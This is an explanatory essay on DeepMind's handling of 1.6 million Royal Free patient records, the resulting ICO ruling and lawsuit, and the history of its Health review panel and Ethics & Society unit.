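# DeepMind's Ethics and Society unit and the DeepMind Health review panel

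## What happened to the Royal Free's patient records, and was it lawful?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company in London, founded in 2010 by Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board, whose members have never described the board in public. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own Brain research team to form Google DeepMind.

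Between 2016 and 2018 DeepMind set up two bodies to examine its own conduct. The Independent Review Panel for DeepMind Health, a group of unpaid outsiders, reviewed the health business the company had launched in February 2016. Ethics & Society, a research unit launched in October 2017, studied the social effects of AI with advice from six outside fellows. Much of the argument over whether DeepMind could oversee itself stems from one health project, in which a hospital trust gave the company identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients.

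The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust (the Royal Free) runs public hospitals in north London. Its clinicians approached DeepMind in July 2015 about building software, although the company had never worked in health care. The result was Streams, a phone app that warns clinicians of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams applies a formula published by NHS England and uses no machine learning. The formula compares a patient's latest blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, with earlier results. If the level has risen sharply, a specialist gets an alert with the patient's test history and past diagnoses.

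Whether the Royal Free could lawfully hand over the records depends on a few legal terms. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, then in force, a data controller decides why and how personal data is used, and a data processor is an outside party that handles the data on the controller's behalf. Direct care, a term from the NHS's confidentiality rules, means the prevention, investigation and treatment of illness in an identified individual. Clinicians may share a record for direct care without asking the patient, because someone who accepts treatment expects the people giving it to see the notes. This is called implied consent.

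### The agreement and the transfer

The fullest account of the deal is Powles and Hodson (2017), *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*. Julia Powles was a legal scholar at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson was the journalist who broke the story. They trace the deal to an eight-page information sharing agreement that the Royal Free signed with Google UK on 29 September 2015. Kidney alerts were only one of the permitted purposes. The agreement also allowed DeepMind to build "real time clinical analytics, detection, diagnosis and decision support" for a range of diagnoses and organ systems. DeepMind could also build a trial platform called Patient Rescue, which would offer analytics to NHS hospitals as a service. No clause restricted the use of AI on the data or expressly addressed keeping the records separate from data Google already held about the same people.

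The trust sent the records in October and November 2015. They identified patients and covered more than five years, back to 2010. According to Powles and Hodson, they included every blood test from the five years before the transfer, demographic details, admissions and discharges from critical care and accident and emergency, and diagnoses ranging from diabetes to broken bones. Nobody told the patients, and the parties did not consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, the data protection regulator), the Health Research Authority or the medical devices regulator. The only outside check before the transfer was a self-assessment form about server security. The trust began its privacy impact assessment on 8 October, after it had signed the agreement.

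Tests of Streams at the hospital began that December. DeepMind had not registered the app as a medical device, and in July 2016 it stopped using Streams for some months to correct this.

DeepMind announced Streams in February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held. Hodson reported the scale of the transfer in *New Scientist* on 29 April. Google and the Royal Free answered that they would use the data only for kidney injury, whatever the agreement permitted, and the trust pointed out in May that patients could opt out. On 10 November 2016, after DeepMind had held the records for a year under the two-year agreement, the parties replaced it with a five-year contract and a separate document on data processing. Royal Free London's *Request for Information* (2016), a letter to the National Data Guardian, described the new terms as clearer and more precise about the scope of the service.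 The new terms also expressly restricted DeepMind from combining the records with other data.

### Was testing an app direct care?

The Royal Free argued that it could share the records Streams needed without asking patients, because Streams was a tool for direct care and clinicians may rely on implied consent to share identifiable records for that purpose.

Fiona Caldicott, who as National Data Guardian advised the government and the NHS on patient confidentiality, rejected the second step. The trust had told her that Streams was not yet in use and that it had only tested a prototype on a small scale. In a letter to the ICO in October, the National Data Guardian (2016) concluded that implied consent could not justify the sharing because no clinician had yet used the app to provide direct care. In December Caldicott made the point more generally in a letter to Stephen Powis, the Royal Free's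 medical director. The letter, *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (National Data Guardian, 2016), treats the development of new technology as outside direct care, even when the finished product will be used to provide it.

Implied consent also depends on what patients would reasonably expect, and Caldicott did not believe the Royal Free's patients expected their records to go to Google DeepMind. This objection would have applied even if testing were a form of care. In another letter, the National Data Guardian (2016) added that the trust had made too little effort to tell patients or let them object.

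In February 2017 she wrote to Powis again, in a letter that leaked to Sky News that May. The Independent quoted her view that the purpose of the transfer was "the testing of the Streams application, and not for the provision of direct care". Royal Free London did not really contest this in its reply. It described the work as safety testing that was now over, and noted that Caldicott accepted the need for such testing and had raised no issue with the live app. Both points are fair, and giving kidney specialists an untested alert system would be reckless, but the need to test does not by itself make it lawful to use identifiable records. The trust could have asked patients for explicit consent. It could also have tried the statutory procedure by which the Health Research Authority's advisers can clear the use of confidential records when asking everyone is impractical, although Powles and Hodson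 doubted that the project fitted it.

### The Information Commissioner's ruling

Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Digital Health, a trade news site, listed four of the Act's principles that her office found the Royal Free had breached.

| Principle | What the Act required | What the ICO found |
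| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fair and lawful processing | The trust had no adequate legal basis for using the records in testing, and had not properly informed patients |
| 3 | Data that are adequate, relevant and not excessive | Testing the app did not justify processing 1.6 million records |
| 6 | Respect for the rights of the people concerned | Patients knew too little about the processing to exercise their rights, such as objecting |
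| 7 | Proper controls, including a sufficient contract with any processor | The 2015 agreement did too little to hold DeepMind to minimal data and limited purposes |

The ICO also criticised the trust for not completing a privacy impact assessment before the project began, according to its letter as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking, a formal promise. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials, explain how it would keep its duty of confidence to patients in future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment, and commission an audit of the trial that the Commissioner could publish. The ICO did not fine the trust, and Streams could go on using the data. A fine was unlikely, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient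 data*, because the ICO would have had to show that the breach was of a kind likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

The ICO ruled against the Royal Free alone. Under the 1998 Act, the data protection principles bound only controllers, and the ICO could fine only controllers. It treated the trust as the controller and DeepMind as its processor, so DeepMind had no breach of the Act to answer for. Some of the press nevertheless reported the ruling as a finding against DeepMind, as in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *NHS and Google DeepMind broke privacy laws with Streams trial* (2017). The ICO made this mistake more likely by headlining its announcement "Royal Free - Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law".

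The weakest point in the official account is still the claim that DeepMind was only a processor. Powles and Hodson wrote that it was arguably a joint controller, because the 2015 agreement was so broad and the company was applying expertise that the trust lacked. They compared it to a firm that tracks rental cars, which counts as a controller under the ICO's guidance because it decides what data to collect and how to analyse it, even though the rental company sets the overall aim. DeepMind cited the same guidance in reply, which reserves seven decisions for the controller, including what data to collect, about whom, for what purpose and for how long. It wrote that the Royal Free had made all seven, and that a processor may choose the technical means.

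DeepMind has a respectable case on the text of the guidance, but there is no reasoned finding on the point. In *Response to DeepMind*, their later reply to the company, Powles and Hodson (2018) complained that the ICO had simply accepted the "processor" label. They quoted Caldicott's observation that parts of the contract looked like an agreement between two controllers. The review panel also obtained its own legal opinion.

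### How much data did a kidney alert need?

The data went back to 2010, so the transfer would have included the record of a woman who was treated at the Royal Free for a broken wrist in 2011 and never returned. DeepMind could not have used her record to help her between November 2015 and January 2017, when clinicians began using Streams on patients. After that, the record might have helped if she had come back and a blood test had shown her kidneys failing. Even then, it would only have given her doctor background information in the app. It would not have triggered the alert, because NHS England's formula uses baseline results from no more than a year earlier.

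Most people in the dataset were closer to her position than to that of a kidney patient. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, puts acute kidney injury at 13 to 18% of people admitted to hospital. At that rate, between 208,000 and 288,000 of the 1.6 million people would have had the condition, and at least 1.3 million would not. This estimate is rough because the rate describes admissions, while the dataset included people who had only passed through accident and emergency, and others who came in several times over five years.

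Powles and Hodson made a similar calculation from the Royal Free's figure of "more than one in six" in-patients, and inferred that as many as five sixths of patients had no direct care relationship with DeepMind. That probably overstates the case against a working app, as they partly conceded, because monitoring also benefits patients whose tests turn out normal. Their stronger objection was that the justification for the transfer, that any patient might one day need the app, would also have entitled DeepMind to the records of every patient in the NHS.

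In May 2017, DeepMind sent the journal a complaint about Powles and Hodson's article with 47 numbered points, 37 of them alleging factual errors or missing evidence. The editor printed it in full in *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018), alongside Powles and Hodson's answers, and rejected the charge that the article had broken the journal's guidelines. DeepMind defended the breadth of the data by arguing that nobody can predict who will develop kidney injury. It said a fit 25-year-old can get it from appendicitis, and a past fracture may matter because of the drugs or diseases that go with it. It also pointed out that family doctors' software holds the records of every registered patient, including those who are well. Powles and Hodson had suggested fetching a patient's history only after the relevant blood test, which DeepMind called clinically unsafe.

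This is a persuasive defence of a hospital record system in daily use, but a much weaker one for the period in dispute, when Streams was a prototype and no doctor was relying on it. DeepMind also insisted that it had built the app with simulated data and no patient data. Powles and Hodson asked what the rest of the records were for if the software did not need them and testing needed only a small sample. The published exchange does not answer that question.

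The two authors did not allege that DeepMind had misused the records or passed them to the rest of Google. They complained that the contract gave patients too little protection if it tried to do either, and that outsiders had no way to check. DeepMind replied that the 2015 agreement allowed access only to staff appointed by DeepMind and Google UK, kept the data inside the European Economic Area and bound the company to the trust's instructions, so linking records to Google accounts would have been a breach. The ICO nevertheless found the contract inadequate.

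DeepMind sounded more contrite in its public post on the day of the ruling than in its letter to the journal. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the company had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules on patient data. They said it had thought of its work as technology for clinicians and had neglected its accountability to patients and the public. "We got that wrong", they wrote, and called it a mistake not to have publicised the work in 2015. They admitted no breach of the law and pointed out that the undertaking recognised DeepMind as a processor acting on the trust's instructions.

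### The audit and the evaluations of Streams

The Royal Free hired Linklaters, a London law firm, to carry out the audit, and published the report in 2018. Linklaters examined Streams as the hospital was then running it and concluded that the trust's use of the app was lawful. It did not reconsider whether the trust had a legal basis for the testing in 2015 and 2016. The audit is therefore good evidence about the live service under the second contract, but it does not change the ICO's finding about the first transfer.

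Supporters of the project had always argued that the app would save lives. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) was the first test of that claim. The team, which included Suleyman and other DeepMind staff, studied emergency patients who already had kidney injury on arrival. At the Royal Free Hospital, Streams sent alerts to a specialist team that followed a set care protocol. Barnet General Hospital, run by the same trust, did not have the new system and served as the comparison. The researchers compared May 2016 to January 2017 with May to September 2017, and their main measure was whether a patient's creatinine had returned to within 120% of its baseline by discharge.

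Recovery did not become noticeably more likely after the launch. The odds of recovery were 1.03 times those before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.87, which does not rule out a large benefit or a large harm. Recovery at the Royal Free Hospital began to improve week by week, but the change in trend was not significantly different from that at Barnet. Deaths within 30 days showed no statistically significant change either.

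In a review of case notes, the share of kidney injuries that staff failed to recognise fell from 12.4% to 3.3% after the app was introduced. Specialists looked at a typical alert within 11.5 minutes, and the median time to stop or adjust a drug harming the kidneys fell from 207.5 minutes to 145. The notes came only from the Royal Free Hospital, so there was no comparison group for these gains. Connell and colleagues also could not separate the app's effect from that of the specialist team and protocol introduced with it. They suggested that many emergency patients arrive too late for a faster alert to change the outcome.

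A second study, *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)*, therefore looked at patients whose kidneys failed after admission. It too found no clear improvement in recovery, though hospital costs fell by about £2,100 per patient, not counting the price of the technology. The evaluations describe a useful tool, but nobody has established its effect on survival. The size of the tool's benefit does not affect whether the trust was entitled to send the records in 2015.

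### Prismall v Google and DeepMind

The ruling brought patients no compensation. Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google UK and DeepMind on behalf of the roughly 1.6 million people whose records were transferred. He used a representative action, in which one person sues for a group without each member having to join. The court rules permit this only if all members have "the same interest" in the claim.

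In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court blocked a mass claim under the Data Protection Act because each person would have had to show individual damage. Prismall therefore relied on the tort of misuse of private information, under which a court can award damages for loss of control over private facts. A claimant must first show a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information, which normally depends on what that person's record contained, how sensitive it was, and whether they had already made it public.

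Prismall's lawyers claimed only for the minimum harm that every patient had suffered, to avoid 1.6 million separate inquiries. The court then had to ask whether the patient with the weakest case, whom the judges called the lowest common denominator, would succeed. Such a patient might have attended once for something minor, left a record with hardly any medical detail, and perhaps mentioned the visit on social media. In May 2023, Mrs Justice Heather Williams held that this claimant had no realistic prospect of proving a reasonable expectation of privacy or of winning more than trivial damages, and she struck out the claim. The Court of Appeal upheld her decision on 11 December 2024. Henderson Chambers' *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (2025) quotes the court's remark that such claims are "always going to be very difficult to bring".

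The transfer included many people who had no need of a kidney alert. This was partly why the ICO considered the data excessive, but in court it also made the group too varied to sue together.

Neither court held that the transfer was lawful. The Royal Free was not a defendant, and the case ended before any trial of what Google and DeepMind had done with the records. A patient with a sensitive history could have brought an individual claim on stronger facts, though the likely damages would rarely have justified the cost. The ICO's finding that the Royal Free broke the Data Protection Act, which the trust had accepted in 2017, was not under appeal.

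## How independent was the review panel, and why did it close?

DeepMind announced its review panel alongside DeepMind Health in February 2016, about two months before *New Scientist* reported the scale of the Royal Free transfer. Some accounts, including one from Research Professional News, a research policy site, in 2018, nevertheless say DeepMind set up the panel in response to concerns about the Royal Free data. Conflicting dates explain some of the confusion. According to the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, DeepMind asked the members to form the panel in June 2016. DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), the company's reply to the panel's first report, gives the date as February. DeepMind may have announced the plan first and settled the details in June. If so, it did not create the panel in response to the scandal, though the reviewers started work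 during it.

### Members, money and powers

Mustafa Suleyman picked the nine reviewers himself. They were Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service; Martin Bromiley, a pilot who campaigns for patient safety; Elisabeth Buggins, a former chair of NHS bodies; Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist; Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*; Donal O'Donoghue, a kidney specialist; Matthew Taylor, head of the Royal Society of Arts; John Tooke, a professor of medicine; and Julian Huppert, a former Member of Parliament, whom the group elected chair.

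In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described unusually generous terms. The reviewers signed a short pledge instead of a secrecy agreement and could talk to the press freely. They set their own agenda and hired outside experts without asking the company. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for this work and for a secretariat, and when they spent £59,315 in the first year, it covered the difference. Their only duty was to publish an annual report. The published terms did not oblige DeepMind to follow their recommendations.

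Suleyman wrote in his page of that report that he had wanted people who would "yell at us" and that he had known none of them before their appointment. The reviewers claimed slightly less, writing that none of them had worked with him and that many had never met him. They called his method of choosing them ad hoc and asked for a better one. They also asked to be paid, because members without an employer willing to donate their time could not keep up with the work.

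DeepMind agreed to an honorarium of £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director of an NHS body. The other new terms, set out by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) in its second report, gave the company more control. The reviewers had to give at least five working days' notice before publishing anything other than the annual report, so that DeepMind could respond. The chair and a company representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI, then Suleyman, would make the final decision. The panel had asked for staggered three-year terms but got one-year appointments, with up to three suggested.

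Five days' notice is mild, and many auditors give more. The company's veto over appointments matters more, because it let the company reject its own reviewers. No reviewer is known to have lost a place this way. The first three people appointed under the new terms, to replace Bracken, Bromiley and Horton, were David Lock, a senior barrister, Maxine Mackintosh of the network One HealthTech, and Jeremy Taylor of the patients' coalition National Voices.

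### The first report and its critics

The panel published its first report on 5 July 2017, two days after the ICO ruled against the Royal Free. The reviewers had expected the ruling earlier and had written their report without it.

The panel hired Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve to assess whether DeepMind had been a data controller or a data processor, whether it had broken the Data Protection Act or a duty of confidence, and whether the blacked-out passages in its published contracts were justified. Wainman, who had access to the full contracts, concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor. He found no evidence that it had broken its agreements with the trust or breached confidence. He criticized the company only for doing too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its own data, which the contracts forbade.

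The panel therefore treated any fault in using the records for testing as the Royal Free's legal responsibility. The reviewers wrote that they had no role in judging the trust, and they had not discussed these matters with it. Their stated concern was the "lack of clarity" in the 2015 agreement, which they noted the parties had since corrected.

The security review was more thorough. First Base Technologies, a testing company, spent two weeks testing the Streams app, the interfaces it used to exchange data with other systems, the servers and the data centre. It did not test the hospital's own systems. It found 11 weaknesses. Ten were low in severity, two in the app and eight in the interfaces. The other, rated medium, was that any logged-in user could change some server files. DeepMind replied that it controlled those logins tightly, but promised to fix the files anyway.

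Doctors recruited with help from the medical royal colleges, the professional bodies for specialists, liked the technology but thought DeepMind had underestimated how hard it would be to introduce in other hospitals. The Royal Free had a dedicated kidney team to answer alerts, which most hospitals lack. Hu-Tech, a consultancy on how people use equipment, noticed that clinicians could not use the screen while wearing surgical gloves. It also questioned a button with the question "Will you see this person", which a doctor could read in more than one way. DeepMind later replaced the yes-or-no answer with three options.

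Phil Booth, coordinator of the patient privacy group medConfidential, thought the reviewers had examined everything closely except the scandal. He wrote that their way of not criticising DeepMind was "to avoid looking at all the things where DeepMind did anything wrong". His group had complained to regulators about the project in 2016 and was hardly neutral. The group also quoted an email that Huppert had sent it on 6 July 2016, a year before the panel's first report. Huppert wrote that, from what the panel had seen so far, DeepMind was clearly committed to the Caldicott Principles, the NHS rules on confidential patient information, and had been honest in public and private.

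Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, was much warmer. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, he praised DeepMind for giving the panel its own budget and wide access without secrecy agreements, and urged other companies handling sensitive data to do the same. However, he wanted future members to be recruited through open applications. Nicola Perrin, who headed Understanding Patient Data, a group that promoted public discussion of health records, found the report rigorous and its authors willing to challenge the company.

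Shah was mostly judging the panel's design, and he was right about it. Few companies let outsiders examine their contracts and servers and then talk freely to reporters. Booth objected to how the reviewers used that freedom. He went too far in saying that DeepMind itself remained in breach of privacy law, because the ICO had ruled only against the trust. But the panel did let a legal classification settle an ethical question. It had written that DeepMind should meet a higher standard than other companies because of its ties to Google. The reviewers could have asked whether the company should have accepted so many records for a test, regardless of who was legally responsible.

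The panel had not asked DeepMind much about its motives either. Burbidge said at the press briefing that the panel had not talked to the company about how its plans for the Royal Free data had changed over time, Quartz reported. Huppert's interpretation was that DeepMind had hoped to apply AI and stepped back when it saw the state of NHS data. The panel could have asked about DeepMind's 2015 application to the Health Research Authority, reported by TechCrunch, for ethical approval to use AI on patient data. The company has always maintained that it never did so with the Royal Free's records.

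Burbidge also told the briefing that Streams used a "different kind" of AI, and DeepMind had to correct her. The mistake was embarrassing, but the report itself correctly stated that the app used no machine learning. A more lasting weakness was that none of the nine panel members specialised in data protection. Jon Baines, who chaired an association of data protection officers and broadly approved of the findings, told Quartz that DeepMind should appoint a data protection specialist.

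The reviewers acknowledged some of their limits. They wrote that they could not examine every aspect of the business, that a one-year term was too short for them to understand it, and that they had written their own rules in a hurry with no model to follow. They also said they would have failed if the public saw them as "uncritical cheerleaders".

### Twelve principles and a question about Alphabet

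In June 2018 the reviewers changed their approach. Much of their first year had gone on deciding whether DeepMind had behaved properly in particular cases. They now wrote 12 principles for any company in health technology, meant to go beyond what the law required:

- People and organisations that supply data should benefit from what the company learns from it.
- The company should involve patients, practitioners and the public.
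- Products should make it easy for staff to do the right thing.
- The company should publish evidence that its products work and avoid overclaiming.
- It should encourage competition and build systems that work with other firms' software.
- It should be a model employer, including on equal pay and the living wage.
- It should obey the letter and spirit of the law, including tax law.
- It should protect patients' privacy.
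- It should keep data secure.
- It should be open about its work and contracts.
- It should not extract excessive profits from the public sector, and should open its accounts on public contracts as far as possible.
- Staff should be able to raise concerns without fear.

DeepMind Health agreed to let the panel judge it by these principles and supplied a self-assessment, which the reviewers printed. The self-assessment was strongest on design and security, where the company could describe specific work. It described the company's legal and clinical safety teams in response to the principle on obeying the law, but left out tax. It promised fair fees in response to the principle on profit, tied where possible to results, but did not mention opening the company's accounts. The panel did not score DeepMind Health on individual principles. It intended to repeat the exercise every year but closed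 before it could.

The most important part of the second report concerned money and control. DeepMind was providing Streams to hospitals essentially free for the first five years, TechCrunch reported, and had not explained how it would eventually make money. The reviewers saw no sign that it planned to sell data or use it for advertising. They could imagine other purposes, including profits in other countries, a better reputation for DeepMind, more customers for Google's cloud storage, and charity. They urged the company to state its purpose publicly, because people would otherwise assume a hidden motive.

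They also worried that hospitals might be unable to leave DeepMind's systems when the price or quality no longer suited them. They found the company's use of open data standards reassuring.

DeepMind's website promised that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". The reviewers pointed out that the company's new breast screening project used Google's cloud, which some readers might see as a broken promise. They considered the cloud service secure and didn't object to it, but they wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant.

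The reviewers' hardest question was what would happen to DeepMind Health's promises if its managers left, or if Alphabet, the parent company of both Google and DeepMind, ordered it to break them. The law and the hospital contracts would still apply, but much of what the panel had been reviewing was voluntary, and a new chief executive could drop it. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind Health find a way to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

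By then, DeepMind Health had accepted most of the panel's practical advice, but it did much less about the recommendations on its relationship with Google.

| What the panel asked for | What DeepMind Health did |
| --- | --- |
| Publish all contracts with public bodies (2017) | Agreed, and put its Streams contracts with four hospital trusts online, with some redactions |
| Fix the security weaknesses (2017) | Fixed some, and in June 2018 still listed others as planned |
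| Develop a public engagement strategy (2017) | Set up a patient user group and held a summit, but had no cohesive plan for what came next |
| Study the effects of Streams on staff management, lawsuits and workforce needs (2017) | Replied that the app was not designed for managing staff, and that its logs could serve as legal evidence |
| Explain the link with Google to the public (2017 and 2018) | Left what the panel still called a "very notable gap" in 2018 |
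| Set out its business model (2018) | Replied that it was still developing one |
| Make its promises outlast its managers and withstand its owners (2018) | Gave no direct answer |

The panel was rather easily satisfied on security. The company had limited how often an outsider could query its systems, but only at login, and had not yet removed an outdated method of encryption. The reviewers still wrote that it had "now dealt with these issues" and saw no need for a second audit.

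Dominic King, the surgeon who led DeepMind Health, replied to the second report on 15 June in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). He repeated that the company could use patient data only on the hospitals' instructions and promised to keep publishing the contracts. This answered the worry about patient records, but King did not address whether DeepMind Health's other commitments, including the panel, would last if Alphabet had other plans.

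### The move to Google

Five months later, on 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They wanted to turn the app into an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere, and said Google's size and experience would help. The team would stay in London under King, within a new health division run from California by David Feinberg, a former hospital executive. DeepMind would keep doing medical research.

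The post did not mention the panel. When reporters asked, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it had been "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global effort. That is a weak reason for ending outside review altogether. The reviewers had written that their principles should apply worldwide, and the panel could have added members from other countries. The company did not explain what would replace the panel.

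Julia Powles, who co-wrote the critique of the original deal, saw the transfer as proof that DeepMind's assurances were worthless unless backed by a contract. She was speaking to the *Financial Times*, in a report republished by BIIA, a trade association for business information companies. Huppert, who had left the chair under the panel's two-year limit, told the paper that the hospitals still had strict control of people's data, "and that won't change".

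Huppert had the stronger argument about the records, because the hospitals' contracts still prevented Google from using them for its own purposes. But Powles was right about the wider promise of separation. DeepMind had spent two years reassuring patients that its health work was separate from Google's, and Google could end that separation by reorganising its own staff.

In April 2019, shortly after Google had scrapped a new external council on AI, *The Wall Street Journal* gave a more complicated explanation for the closure. It reported that the reviewers and the company had disagreed over access to information, whether the panel's recommendations should be binding, and the panel's independence from Google. Huppert disagreed with this account. Another claim was that the reviewers' freedom to speak had backfired, because DeepMind shared less with people who had not signed a secrecy agreement.

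The annual reports offer little support for that claim, although it is plausible, since a company has good reason to hide an unfinished product from someone who may discuss it with a journalist. The reviewers saw unredacted contracts, described DeepMind as "very open with us" in 2017, and had detailed conversations about its unsettled business plans in 2018. They did not complain in print about their access. The dispute over independence is much easier to believe, because in their second report the reviewers were already asking DeepMind to protect itself from Alphabet, its parent company. Their recommendations had never been binding, and DeepMind had just left the most awkward one unanswered.

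The reviewers had planned a final report on the lessons of the experiment but do not appear to have published it, so they have never fully explained their side of the closure in public.

### What happened to the contracts and to Streams

The hospitals had more say in the move than the panel did, because their contracts were with DeepMind and each trust had to agree before Google could take over. The process lasted until September 2019. Five of the six trusts working with DeepMind transferred their agreements, according to Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019). They were the Royal Free, Imperial College Healthcare, Taunton and Somerset, Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London Hospitals. The last two had supplied scans for research and did not use Streams.

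Yeovil District Hospital declined to move its contract to Google. It had worked with DeepMind to see whether Streams would help its doctors and concluded that it did not need the app. Taunton and Somerset had stopped using Streams after a pilot in 2018, but moved its contract to Google because two years remained on it. That left the Royal Free and Imperial as the only trusts using the app.

The Royal Free remained the data controller. It announced that Streams would move to Google's cloud, partly to extend the app to Barnet Hospital. The reviewers had asked DeepMind to explain this sort of connection a year earlier. The move did not give Google permission to use the records for its own purposes, but a patient who had read "never be connected to Google accounts or services" could reasonably have been surprised.

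Google announced in August 2021 that it would shut Streams down. Olsen reported in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* that nearly all the trusts had stopped using it by then. The Royal Free, whose original five-year partnership was almost over, was still using the app and planned to continue for the near future. The announcement came days after reports that Google was breaking up its health division, but the company said it had decided to retire the app before that. It wanted to focus on Care Studio, a tool for searching medical records that it was testing in American hospitals. Streams had still not become the AI assistant that DeepMind's founders had promised when they handed it over.

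## What was the Ethics & Society unit meant to do, and what became of it?

DeepMind launched Ethics & Society on 3 October 2017, between the review panel's first and second reports. The unit's main work was research on the effects of AI on society, a much wider subject than the one business the panel examined.

Both of the unit's leaders came from policy. According to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017), Verity Harding had advised Nick Clegg when he was Britain's deputy prime minister before becoming a policy manager at DeepMind, and Sean Legassick had been a policy adviser there. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) announced that the unit would help the people who build AI to act ethically, and help the public foresee and steer what the technology does to society. They also hoped to challenge assumptions, "including our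 own".

The unit started with eight full-time staff, and DeepMind wanted about 25 within a year. It would publish research from early 2018, according to The Verge's *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* (2017). Its work had six themes: privacy, transparency and fairness; economic effects; governance and accountability; managing AI risk; the morality and values of AI systems; and using AI on the world's complex problems. The questions under these themes were broad, such as what new risks emerge when AI systems start to interact with each other and with existing human systems (quoted in BrainStation's *DeepMind’s New Research Team is Diving into AI Ethics*).

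DeepMind drew up five principles for the work with the help of the Fellows, other academics and civil society groups. Science Trends, a science news site, explained them in some detail:

- AI should serve the social and environmental good.
- Research should be rigorous and evidence-based, and open to peer review and criticism.
- The unit should be open about its partners, projects and funding. Its grants would be unrestricted, and it would not try to influence the results of studies it paid for.
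- It should draw on many disciplines and points of view.
- It should support public as well as academic debate.

The third principle is the easiest to check, because it commits the unit to disclosing particular things.

DeepMind also announced nine partner institutions, including the AI Now Institute at New York University, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, a policy institute at the University of Bath, and the Institute for Public Policy Research, a London think tank.

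### What the Fellows could do

The six Fellows were better known than the staff. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had written *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of very capable AI. Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs were economists, and Sachs specialised in development. Christiana Figueres had led the United Nations' work on climate change. James Manyika chaired the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. Edward Felten was a computer scientist at Princeton.

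DeepMind said that the Fellows would "provide oversight, critical feedback and guidance for our research strategy and work program". This oversight applied to the unit's research plans. A Fellow could tell the unit that it was studying the wrong question or ignoring an important group of people. DeepMind did not announce that Fellows could stop a product or inspect a contract. It also did not announce a budget for the Fellows or a duty to report to the public, both of which the health reviewers had.

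The Fellows were also unpaid, an arrangement the health reviewers had objected to three months earlier. Working without pay may have made the Fellows less dependent on the company, but it limited how much scrutiny anyone could expect from six busy people.

The staff had no stated power over products either. The Verge reported that they would work in parallel with the people building DeepMind's products but would not help make them. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported "no indication" that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) suggested more hopefully that an in-house ethics team could steer the company away from misusing its technology. The first of the unit's two aims allowed for this, but Legassick and Harding did not say how it would happen.

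Some coverage overstated the unit's outside supervision. Science Trends reported that Richard Horton and Mike Bracken would review the unit's conclusions, but they sat on the health panel, which had no role in the unit.

Critics focused on the unit's independence. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence*, a blog post written in the days after the launch, predicted that the unit would be an important source of knowledge but could not win public confidence as an independent adviser, because it was part of DeepMind and therefore of Google. According to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017), Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch asked how a company that meant to profit from AI could fund impartial research into its ethics. Unrestricted grants partly resolve this problem for outside researchers, but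 not for the unit's own staff, who worked for DeepMind.

### Was it a response to the Royal Free affair?

The launch came exactly three months after the Information Commissioner ruled against the Royal Free, and several trade publications connected the two, SiliconANGLE in its headline. TechCentral.ie, in *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017), expected the launch to go some way towards repairing DeepMind's image.

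The company said the unit had been in development for 18 months, or for more than 18 months according to IBTimes UK. Eighteen months before the launch was the start of April 2016, and *New Scientist* reported the scale of the patient data transfer on 29 April. If the company's figure is right, work on the unit began before the scandal, but perhaps only a few weeks before, and a round figure like 18 months could be off by that much.

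Other dates make the claim more believable. DeepMind announced the health review panel in February 2016. The ethics board that Google had promised in 2014 first met in early 2016, according to a *Guardian* report repeated by Silicon Republic. DeepMind therefore seems to have been working on ethics bodies that winter and spring, before outsiders knew how many hospital records it held.

DeepMind may still have had a public relations motive, despite the unit's early start. By October 2017 it badly needed good publicity, and a research unit with no say over the company's products was an easy way to get it. Mustafa Suleyman predicted that people would ask "Isn't this just in-housing", and said he had the same concerns. The Royal Free affair may well have influenced when and how DeepMind presented the unit, though it probably did not give the company the idea.

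### What the unit produced

The unit's public events had the clearest start. The day after the launch, the Royal Society (2017), Britain's national academy of sciences, announced that it would hold a series of public lectures with DeepMind in 2018 on AI research and its consequences. The series was part of the Society's existing machine learning programme, which had produced a major report earlier in 2017.

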